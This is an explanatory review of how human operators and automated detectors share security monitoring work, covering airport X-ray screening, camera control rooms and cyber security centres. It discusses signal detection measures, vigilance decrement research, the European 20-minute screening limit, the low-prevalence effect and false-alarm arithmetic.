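# Human operators and stress in AI-assisted security monitoring: where automation can and cannot replace human judgement

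## Security monitoring work and what AI changes in it

Security monitoring is the continuous inspection of a place, a flow of goods or a computer network for signs of a threat. Airports, railways, prisons, shopping centres and companies employ people to do it. For most of its history, a guard watched screens or studied X-ray images, and whoever noticed something also decided what to do about it. Software now does a growing share of the detection. A detector, the automated part of the system, marks an image, event or object as suspicious and raises an alert. An operator, the person on duty, judges whether the alert is right. What the operator contributes depends a good deal on which cases reach them and what they are allowed to do about those cases.

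### Three workplaces

In a camera control room, the operator watches a wall of screens showing feeds from many cameras, and usually handles door alarms, a radio and a telephone too. Most hours are uneventful. The operator cycles through the feeds, follows anyone behaving oddly from one camera to the next, finds out why a door alarm went off, sends a guard to look, and writes up the log. In ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, an opinion piece for security managers, Jordan Hill gives "Door forced at main entrance" as a typical alert. Older systems pass that message on unchanged. Hill, who co-founded HiveWatch, a company that sells newer systems, says these first check the video from the door and the signals from other sensors, then either close the case or send it to a person with the evidence attached.

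At a baggage checkpoint the operator is a screener, who inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited articles. Many airports allow 15 seconds per image, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). European Union rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from images, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. Screeners spend the rest of the hour on other duties. At the airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, screeners rotated among four checkpoint positions, usually about every 20 minutes. Some airports have moved image inspection to a quiet room away from the lanes. A remote screener who rejects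 a bag also marks where the suspicious article is and whether it looks like a gun, a knife or a bomb.

Operators in a cyber security operations centre, called analysts, work through a queue of alerts about computers and user accounts, such as a sign-in from an unexpected country or a program that has started to encrypt files. For each alert, the analyst opens the underlying records, checks who owns the account and what else happened on the machine, and then closes the case as harmless, investigates further or passes it to a more senior colleague. Analysts spend much of an ordinary hour establishing that odd events had innocent causes.

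### From sensor to response

Suppose a passenger's bag holds a laptop with a bomb built into it. The X-ray machine, which is the sensor, records the bag from two angles. The detector scores how strongly some region of the image resembles explosive material. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, the detector raises an alert, which the screener sees as a red frame around the suspect area. The screener then chooses "OK" or "NOT OK". If the screener chooses "NOT OK", a colleague carries out the response, which is to test the bag for traces of explosive, open it, or both.

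Other kinds of security monitoring follow much the same chain. In video surveillance, a camera supplies pictures, a model scores how likely they are to show, for example, a person climbing a fence, and the response is to send a guard or call the police. In cyber security, the sensors are programs that record activity on computers and networks, and the response may be to lock an account or disconnect a computer from the network.

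Whoever configures the detector chooses the threshold. As long as harmless and dangerous cases overlap in their scores, no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed threats. The following invented counts describe one detector at two thresholds, for 1,000 bags of which 40 contain a threat.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threats detected (hits) | 30 | 36 |
| Threats missed | 10 | 4 |
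| Harmless bags marked (false alarms) | 48 | 144 |
| Harmless bags cleared | 912 | 816 |

Prevalence, the share of bags that contain a threat, is 4% in both columns. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, the share of threats that the detector marks, from 75% to 90%. It also raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the detector marks, from 5% to 15%. The detector marks six more threats but also 96 more harmless bags, so the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, drops from 38% to 20%.

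People have thresholds too. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, set out the standard account, signal detection theory. An inspector gathers some amount of evidence that a bag holds a threat. Dangerous bags yield more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the inspector says "threat" whenever the evidence passes a personal cut-off, the criterion. Sensitivity is how well the inspector tells dangerous bags from harmless ones. Response tendency is how readily the inspector says "threat", which is a matter of where the criterion lies. The most common measure of sensitivity is

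d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. Both columns of the table give a d′ of 2.32. The detector at the low threshold is no better at telling bombs from laptops; it is only quicker to raise an alert.

Sterchi and colleagues used instructions to change the criterion by which professional screeners cleared bags. Thirty-one screeners inspected 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited article. In some blocks they worked as they would at a checkpoint, and in others they were to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded from the analysis ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the hit rate for articles familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, while the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%. The median time for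 a correct decision on a harmless bag also rose, from 5.9 to 9.5 seconds. Eye tracking showed no significant change in how often the screeners looked at the prohibited article, which suggests that they searched about as well as before but judged what they saw differently.

The same experiment exposed a flaw in d′. It fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as though the screeners had become worse at the task. The formula assumes that evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags, but threats differ widely in how hard they are to see, which may spread the evidence for dangerous bags more. An alternative measure allows for this:

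d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)],

where s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. With s at 0.6, a value that earlier studies had found, the figure hardly moved (2.03 and 2.08). The correction matters in practice. On this measure a screener who went from a 75% to a 90% hit rate with no gain in skill would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 26%, well above the 15% in the table.

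### Four ways to divide the work

Without a detector, the operator sees every image unmarked and makes every decision. Buser and colleagues drew their data from X-ray machines without detectors, and a guard watching an ordinary video wall is in the same position.

A detector can instead put red frames around objects in the images, while the screener still inspects every bag. The screener must then decide whether the frame is right and whether the rest of the bag is safe. The second task remains large because the explosives detectors that Huegli and colleagues describe do not mark guns or knives. Current models of the more advanced type detect 75–90% of explosives and wrongly mark 6–20% of harmless bags, so the screener must also expect some bombs to appear without a frame.

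Under automatic referral, every bag with an alert goes straight to a physical check, and the screener cannot cancel the alert. A colleague judges the marked bags by searching and swabbing them, which gives better evidence than an X-ray image but takes longer. The screener still inspects the unmarked images for weapons and for any explosives the detector missed.

Alarm-only viewing gives automation the largest role. The operator sees only the cases that the detector has marked and decides whether each alert is right; everything else passes without human inspection. Airports have long screened hold baggage this way. The task there is narrower, since passengers cannot reach their suitcases in flight and only a working bomb is dangerous. Cabin baggage requires a detector that also recognises weapons. Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC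 certification* that one such product, from Smiths Detection, has European certification for alarm-only work. Cyber security centres mostly work this way too, because no analyst could read all the records that a large network produces.

A little arithmetic brings out what is at stake in the choice. Let D be the detector's hit rate, c the chance that an operator upholds a correct alert, and h the chance that an operator finds a threat the detector has missed. If a physical search always finds what is there, the system as a whole detects

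- D × c + (1 − D) × h of all threats with highlighting,
- D + (1 − D) × h with automatic referral,
- D × c with alarm-only viewing.

If D = 0.75, c = 0.8 and h = 0.5 (again invented values), the detection rate is 72.5% with highlighting, 87.5% with automatic referral and 60% with alarm-only viewing. The rate with highlighting is slightly below the 75% the detector would achieve if someone opened every bag it marked. However, the screener reduces the number of searches. At the high threshold in the table, automatic referral means opening 48 harmless bags per thousand because of the detector's alerts, and a screener who correctly cancels three quarters of those alerts reduces that to 12. A human check on alerts therefore reduces searches but can only lose detections, whereas a human check on unmarked bags can add them. Claims that a person makes the system safer often fail to distinguish between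 these two kinds of check.

### Measuring screeners with inserted threats

Real bombs are too rare to show an airport how well its screeners detect threats, so many airports use threat image projection. The system picks a stored X-ray image of a threat at random and merges it into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Otherwise, the bag is searched. Projections appear in roughly 1–4% of bags, and the system records each one as a hit or a miss. Airports use projections partly to keep screeners in practice and give them feedback they would otherwise lack. In the European Union, a screener whose recorded hit rate falls below a set minimum must take further training.

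Buser and colleagues tested whether the records should be given that weight, using about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years. A screener's score needed about 100 projections to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. The airport used projections on 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to check about 3,400 bags to see that many. Textbooks recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which requires more projections. The scores did predict results in covert tests, in which recruited people tried to carry real prohibited articles through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that projection ranks screeners sensibly.

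As an absolute figure, the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from one airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to pass through another object or sat at an odd angle, or because no attacker would have hidden it there. The problem was mainly with images of loose items in trays, 65% of which were judged unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of projections, but they would probably detect a smaller share of real threats, because attackers try to conceal them.

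Records from projection into real bags also usually contain no false alarm rate, which makes hit rates hard to interpret. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 32* (2024) compared screeners at the lane with screeners in a remote room, across 669,168 decisions by 1,706 people, and found a higher hit rate and slightly slower decisions in the remote room. The quiet surroundings may have improved detection, or remote screeners may have been readier to say "threat", and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Differences between individual screeners were larger than the difference between the two locations.

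### Bainbridge's argument about what is left for people

The best-known objection to dividing work this way predates all of these detectors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed chemical plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that has been given little thought. The main two are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

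People are bad at checking automated systems. Bainbridge cited wartime and post-war research on watchkeeping, which found that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be looking for a failure. If the designers installed the computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator also has no sound basis for overruling it.

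Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and operators learn how a process behaves by handling it and seeing the results. An operator who has spent a year supervising may be a beginner again, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would never gain.

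Hill's case for automation in security control rooms contradicts this. In Hill's view, software handles the 90% of situations that follow known patterns, and people, relieved of tedium, apply their judgement to the exceptions. Bainbridge would accept the description but dispute the result, because people learned to recognise the exceptions partly by handling the ordinary cases. *Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with scattered evidence, mostly from process control and aviation, so its application to security needs testing. How well it fits also depends on how the work is divided. Highlighting leaves the screener with exactly the supervisory task that Bainbridge described. Alarm-only viewing removes the long watch, but people can no longer catch what the detector misses, and an analyst or screener who sees only marked cases gets less practice in recognising what is normal.

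Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly do the work manually or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Bainbridge also suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to act. Another option Bainbridge considered was artificially increasing the number of events to keep operators alert, but the proposal came with a warning against faking computer failures, since operators would stop trusting the computer. Threat image projection largely avoids that problem because it adds simulated threats to images of bags without faking failures of the detector.

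## How attention changes during a watch

Bainbridge's doubts about human monitors drew on research that began during the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The observers had extensive training and strong reasons to concentrate, but they missed more of the faint marks on the screen as a patrol went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. His findings are probably the basis for the time limit that European airports apply to X-ray screening, although a screener's job differs from a radar observer's in important ways.

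### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth used a plain dial in place of a radar screen. Its single pointer moved in small jumps, about one a second. Roughly 12 times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance. Participants watched the dial, typically for two hours, and had to press a button whenever they saw a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press).

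Psychologists call such a fall in detection, or a slowing of responses, the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments reproduced it. In most laboratory tasks the fall is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research. Urging participants to be especially attentive had no effect, so lack of willingness seems a poor explanation. Simple exhaustion also seems a poor explanation, since answering a telephone gives little rest.

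### Three explanations and their predictions

Resource theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental capacity. As the supply runs down, observers become worse at telling signals from harmless events. They detect fewer signals, raise as many false alarms or more, and respond more slowly. Faster work should use up the supply sooner, and in laboratory tests the decline in performance is usually steeper when events follow each other quickly. In Grier et al. (2003), some participants pressed a button for each rare signal, as in Mackworth's test. Others pressed it for every ordinary event and held back when a signal appeared, which was intended to make responding mindless. From participants' ratings of workload and stress, the researchers concluded that the decline reflects the limits of effortful attention, not mindlessness. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention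 Paradox*, object that a depleted supply does not explain why performance can fall so soon, or recover so quickly after a brief break.

According to underload theory, performance declines during a watch because the work is monotonous. When almost every event is harmless, responding becomes a habit and the observer's mind drifts. The observer then misses signals but also raises fewer false alarms. The theory makes no clear prediction about response speed, because a distracted person may react late or may quickly press the usual key out of habit. It predicts that quiet periods are the most dangerous. Sharpe and Tyndall object that performance also declines in complex tasks that do not easily become habitual.

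A third explanation comes from differences in response speed. In most vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals and respond more slowly as time passes. In industrial inspection and X-ray screening, they also detect fewer signals but respond faster. *Divergent response-time patterns in vigilance decrement tasks* (Rubinstein, 2020) reports three experiments on the cause of this difference. It depended mainly on how participants had to respond when a signal was present and when it was absent, not on the type of task or whether the computer set the pace. A screener has to give an answer for every bag, so the easiest way to save effort is to stop searching early and answer "OK". Participants in Mackworth's test did not have this shortcut because they pressed a button only for signals.

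Rubinstein proposed that the attention system gradually withdraws effort from work that brings little reward. It does this strategically, though not necessarily consciously, before any mental resource has run out. Checkpoint screeners should therefore detect fewer threats, raise fewer false alarms and decide faster as time passes. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, add that these changes should be greatest when task load (the number of images per minute) is high, because there is more effort to save.

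| Explanation | Hits | False alarms | Speed | Task load at which the change is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Fall | Level or rising | Slower | High |
| Understimulation | Fall | Fall | No clear prediction | Low |
| Strategic saving of effort | Fall | Fall | Faster, if every case needs an answer | High |

These explanations can all be partly right. Klein and Feltmate conclude from 75 years of research that no single cause explains every decrement, and that several often act together in proportions that vary with the task.

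### Seeing less or reporting less

A fall in hits can come from lower sensitivity or from a more cautious response tendency. Feedback or instructions might correct the response tendency, but an operator who has lost sensitivity needs relief.

Researchers have argued since the early 1960s about how much of the change is in response tendency and how much is in sensitivity. Most early experiments found a change only in response tendency. One reason is that participants begin by expecting more signals than they get and adjust as they learn how rare signals are, which requires no fatigue. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the great majority. They interpreted this as a real loss of ability, which in some kinds of task grew larger as events came faster.

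Critics have since shown that a change in response tendency can look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer detects 95 of 100 signals and wrongly reports 1 of 100 harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 4. Later the observer becomes more cautious, with no loss of ability, and detects only 80 signals. The true false alarm rate should now be below one in a thousand, so the researcher will probably count no false alarms in 100 harmless events. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often enter half a false alarm instead. This gives a d′ of 3.4, and the observer seems to have become worse at the task. The problem is widespread because false alarms are very rare in many vigilance experiments.

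Researchers can distinguish changes in sensitivity, response tendency and attention by varying the strength of the signals and plotting how often people answer "yes" at each strength. If the curve moves sideways, response tendency has changed; if it flattens, sensitivity has fallen; and if people miss even obvious signals, their attention must have lapsed completely at times. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found evidence of all three changes in 99 young adults. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger test, in which 356 participants judged the distance between two small marks 40 times a minute against a flickering background. The researchers chose those conditions to provoke a loss of sensitivity but found decisive evidence against one. Participants became more cautious, had more lapses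 and, when guessing, guessed "yes" less often. A reanalysis of data from an earlier study traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a flaw in the statistical model.

Most of this research used faint or fleeting sights and sounds. An analyst in a cyber security centre judges legible words and numbers, and the evidence for tasks like this is less consistent. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed participants columns of four three-digit readings and asked whether the numbers came from a "signal" range or an ordinary one. Lapses became more frequent between the first and last four minutes, but participants also estimated the average more precisely, which partly offset the lapses and left a modest overall effect on detection. In a simulated cyber security task that was closer to the real job, participants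 searched records of internet traffic for signs of an attack. They detected fewer signs as time went on, and also when the records arrived faster.

### Ninety minutes of camera surveillance

Camera surveillance resembles the clock test more closely than baggage screening does. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) point out that signals in classic vigilance experiments appear and vanish at a pace the observer cannot control. In the 42 studies that See's group pooled, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, so a moment's inattention could cause a miss that the observer could not correct. A baggage screener can stop the belt, or run it backwards, and look at a bag again. Someone watching live video is more like the radar observer, because a theft may be over in seconds. Within security work, the laboratory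 findings are therefore most likely to apply in the camera control room.

Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, studied 42 full-time camera operators. The operators watched a 90-minute video, filmed to protect property at a heavy industrial site, and had to report four kinds of behaviour. As a group, they showed no vigilance decrement.

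That average combined operators whose detection changed in different ways. The researchers added 31 novices and divided the operators into specialists and generalists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Detection declined over time among the novices and generalists, while the specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. Sharpe and Tyndall cite research on camera operators to support a broader claim, that attention declines rapidly regardless of expertise or motivation. The specialists' results are evidence against that claim. However, the operators were not randomly assigned to specialist work. Specialists may have resisted the decline because of their experience, or employers may have chosen people for those jobs who concentrate unusually well. The groups may also have differed in motivation during the test.

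The participants' overall performance is more troubling than how it changed over time. They detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. An operator can therefore be unreliable from the first minute, even if performance does not decline. In one set of older laboratory experiments, people who monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours also showed little or no decline but missed signals throughout. Another experiment, with three displays, found a marked decline that began with the first signal. National Academies Press describes the conflict as unresolved, so these experiments offer little guidance on how many screens an operator can watch.

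A companion analysis of the same 73 people recorded outward signs that a viewer had stopped engaging with the video. Most participants alternated between engagement and disengagement, apparently to cope with the demands of the task. Almost a quarter disengaged during the first 30 minutes, while a third showed no sign of disengaging in the full 90 minutes. People who disengaged detected fewer targets. Attention seems to have come and gone rather than steadily declined, although an observer can judge only visible behaviour, and a person may stare at a screen while thinking of something else.

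### X-ray screening in the laboratory and at the airport

Records of threat image projection provide evidence from real baggage screening. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez used such records from one airport to examine sessions of up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, time on task had no effect by itself. When screeners inspected fewer than about 5.4 images a minute, or one every 11 seconds, their hit rate for projected threats stayed stable. When they worked faster than that, the hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

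Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, then tested a full hour in a simulation. One group of professional screeners took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other group worked without a pause. Neither group became worse at the task, as measured by d_a. Behaviour did change, though. In the condition where one image in eight contained a threat, false alarms fell between the first and second 20-minute periods, and decisions became steadily quicker. The screeners had become less ready to say "threat" without losing sensitivity. Those who worked without breaks did report slightly more distress, as Sterchi (2023) notes in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening?*

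An hour of screening in a simulation, with no passengers waiting, may not reflect an hour at an airport, so the 2023 field study followed screeners at an international airport for 18 weeks. The researchers randomly divided screeners at one checkpoint into two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 people in the study group screened for up to 60 minutes at a time and could stop earlier if they felt tired, while the 19 in the control group kept to about 20 minutes. Everyone worked in a remote room close to the checkpoint and had 20 seconds to decide on each bag. Together they inspected 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

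The two groups had almost identical results. The study group detected 85.5% of projected threats and the control group 85.7%. The study group sent 11.3% of bags for a manual search and took 3.6 seconds per image, compared with 12.0% and 3.8 seconds for the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Within the study group, the hit rate fell over a session when task load was high but showed no significant decline when load was low or average. The paper's text gives the interaction between time and load as +0.140, which would mean that high load protects screeners from this decline, but its results table gives an odds ratio of 0.869, which corresponds to −0.140. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the table agrees with the paper's graph and conclusion.

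The odds ratios in the table also show roughly how large the effect is for an average screener around midday. At high load, the predicted hit rate falls from about 87% at one standard deviation before the mean time in the session to about 81% at one standard deviation after it. At average load it falls from 87% to 85%, a change that could be due to chance, and at low load it rises slightly.

Underload theory fits these results poorly, because it predicts the largest decline when there is little to do. Resource theory correctly predicts a decline at high load, but it also predicts slower decisions. Screeners instead decided faster and sent fewer bags for a search as a session went on, whatever the load. Buser and colleagues therefore favour Rubinstein's explanation, which fits all of these results.

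Some features of the study weaken that conclusion. The researchers measured task load as the number of images a screener had inspected per minute since the start of the session. That figure depends on how many bags arrive and how fast the screener chooses to work. A high load may have made screeners hurry, but hurrying may also have raised the measured load. Like most projection records, the airport's lacked a false alarm rate, so it is uncertain whether the missing hits came from lower sensitivity or a different response tendency.

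The study also provides less evidence about the final minutes of an hour than its design suggests, because sessions in the study group lasted only 35 minutes on average. Many ended early for operational reasons, but in 129 cases the screeners themselves decided to stop. If people stop when their concentration fails, the data for the late minutes come mostly from people who were still alert, and will understate how much performance would decline in a compulsory 60-minute session.

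### Night shifts

Time of day, as well as time on task, may affect attention. In the laboratory, attention is poor just after waking, peaks later in the morning, dips after midday, recovers, and then drops sharply late in the evening. To see whether screeners follow the same rhythm, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analysed about four million responses from 1,437 screeners at a European airport. About 82,000 of these were to projected threats.

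The bags change over the day, so comparing one hour with another would have been misleading. For example, business travellers with light luggage fly earlier than families with fuller bags. The researchers therefore compared people working at the same hour who had started their shifts at different times, and so had presumably been awake for different lengths of time. They also compared whole night shifts (starting between midnight and 3 a.m.), early morning shifts (3 to 6 a.m.) and standard morning shifts (6 to 8 a.m.).

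The time screeners took over each image rose and fell in the same pattern as in laboratory studies. Hit rates did not differ significantly between shifts. False alarm rates were slightly higher on night and early morning shifts than on standard ones, but did not differ between the two. Both shifts probably cut into sleep, since someone who starts work at 4 a.m. has to get up at about 2 a.m.

Screeners reject fewer bags after a long time at the screen, whereas those on night and early morning shifts reject more harmless ones. At this airport, the measurable effect of night work was more unnecessary searches, with no clear increase in missed threats. An earlier laboratory study with non-professionals also found a steady hit rate and more false alarms during a simulated night shift.

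The airport could not release its rosters, so the researchers inferred each shift from a screener's first and last recorded activity. Screeners typically worked for about 20 minutes before moving to another position. The results therefore show the performance of tired people in short sessions, and may not apply to a guard who watches cameras alone from midnight to morning.

### The European 20-minute limit

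EU Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 contains the 20-minute rule. The rule is easy to follow at a checkpoint, because screeners can swap places with colleagues who search bags or guide passengers. A remote screening room may have no other work nearby, and CASRA reports that airports find it difficult to organise the compulsory ten-minute pause there. Much of the research on the subject was prompted by airports wanting longer sessions.

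Nobody has cited a study of X-ray screening as the source of the 20-minute limit. Buser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was a precaution without clear empirical support. In 2023 they reported a belief that it came from vigilance research in the tradition of Mackworth, but their source was a conversation with an airport security expert. Speed and colleagues, writing for the agency that employs US screeners, reported that those screeners worked at the X-ray machine for up to 30 minutes at a time and that the origin of this limit was also unclear.

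Vigilance research would be an odd basis for a 20-minute limit. If bag screening followed the laboratory pattern, at least half of the decline would occur in the first 15 minutes, so the limit would come too late to prevent most of it. Speed and colleagues also doubt that the pattern applies, because screeners control the pace, can look at an image for as long as the rules allow, and have natural interruptions, such as searching a bag or asking a colleague for advice. They reviewed studies of inspection and bag screening and found an early decline in some, a late decline in others, and no decline in several.

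At the airport that Meuter and Lacherez studied, hits at high load fell by five percentage points between the 20th and 30th minutes. A 20-minute limit would prevent that drop, which is the best argument for having one. The best argument against it is that neither that airport nor the one in the four-month study showed a significant decline at low and average loads, when a fixed limit would still apply. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports might allow 30 to 40 minutes, but only if further trials, first in remote rooms and then at the noisier checkpoints, give similar results. That caution seems right, because their evidence comes from one airport where screeners could stop when they wished.

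### Time on watch and differences between people

In baggage screening, the evidence so far suggests that performance declines mainly in busy sessions, and at one airport mostly after the first 20 minutes. Only about 15% of images in the four-month study were at or above the load that the researchers treated as high, so eliminating high load would have improved the airport's overall hit rate only slightly. In camera surveillance, the decline depended more on who was watching, since generalists and novices got worse over 90 minutes but specialists did not.

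In the four-month study, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time on task, task load, time of day and date combined. In the same statistical model, a screener one standard deviation below the average detects about 77% of projected threats under ordinary conditions, and a screener one standard deviation above it detects about 92%. This gap of 15 percentage points is larger than the fall of about six points during a session at high load.

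Some of the gap may reflect response tendency, because a screener who rejects more bags will also catch more threats. Buser and colleagues still conclude that airports might gain more by attending to differences between screeners than by controlling task load. Screeners also differed in how long they could comfortably continue. In a survey at the end, 15 members of the study group said that screening became difficult after an average of 39 minutes, with a standard deviation of nine. Differences between screeners also explained about a quarter of the variation in the length of sessions they ended by choice, while neither task load nor the number of weeks into the study had a significant effect.

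## Rare threats, false alarms and ignored alerts

Even a rested operator is more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. Rarity also increases the share of the detector's alerts that are false. Operators who have seen many false alerts may ignore a correct one.

### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were just as visible when they were rare, but the volunteers decided sooner that there was nothing to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

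Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

Some of these misses may have been slips, since people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row can press the key before they have finished thinking. In one experiment, observers caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. However, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that observers who could correct themselves still missed many rare weapons in X-ray images of bags, so slips cannot explain every miss.

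*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis of this research, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which about half of the images contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rare, observers were much less ready to report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the more precise studies found smaller shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

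Feedback made the shift larger. In many experiments, participants learn after every image whether they were right, and when targets are rare, the feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing there. A baggage screener who clears an ordinary bag gets no such confirmation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that constant confirmation strengthens the habit of answering "no", and that laboratory studies may therefore overstate the effect in real workplaces. They cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, in both of which the shift appeared only with feedback.

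Threat prevalence also affects professional screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports an experiment in which newly trained US screeners inspected five sets of bags. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, although practice may explain part of it. Prevalence again changed response tendency in a one-hour simulation that Buser and colleagues ran with experienced screeners. Across the pooled studies, professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

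The rarity of each kind of threat seems to matter too. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed records from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice in recognising the rarest items, so expectation cannot explain the whole gap.

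This gives airports another reason to use threat image projection. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that inserted threats raise prevalence, which makes screeners more likely to detect a threat. If screeners behave like the players, though, projection will help least with kinds of weapon missing from the image library.

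### Why most alerts are false

Software is not discouraged by how rarely threats occur, and its hit rate and false alarm rate can stay the same at any prevalence. But even if both rates stay the same, the positive predictive value (PPV) of its alerts, which is the share that are real threats, falls as threats become rarer.

Suppose that a detector with hit rate h and false alarm rate f inspects N bags, and that a share p of them contain a threat. There are Np dangerous bags, so the detector raises hNp correct alerts. There are N(1 − p) harmless bags, so it also raises fN(1 − p) false alerts. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives

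PPV = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

If 10 of 100,000 bags contain a threat, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would raise 9 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 560 would be correct. Even cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave about 1,000 false alerts, and more than 99% of alerts would still be wrong.

| | 5% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate | Detector switched off |
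|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| PPV | 0.18% | 0.89% | – |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The bottom row shows why a detector's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Accuracy is the share of all bags that the detector classifies correctly, and almost all bags are harmless. A detector that never raises an alert misses every threat but is wrong about only 10 bags in 100,000, so it is more accurate than both working detectors. A buyer needs to know the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how common threats will be.

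The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (h / f) × p / (1 − p).

In the first example h / f is 18, so an alert makes the odds of a threat 18 times higher. The odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alert and are still only about 1 to 555 after it. For at least half of the alerts to be correct at the same hit rate, the detector could wrongly mark no more than about one in 11,000 harmless bags. A perfect hit rate would hardly help, since it would add only one correct alert to the 9. The same arithmetic applies in cyber security, where the number of events is far larger.

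### The cry-wolf effect

In July 2012, three intruders, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, a US nuclear site in Tennessee that stores uranium. The alarm equipment worked as designed, but security officers ignored the alarm. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) reports that the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the storage building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and assumed they were maintenance workers.

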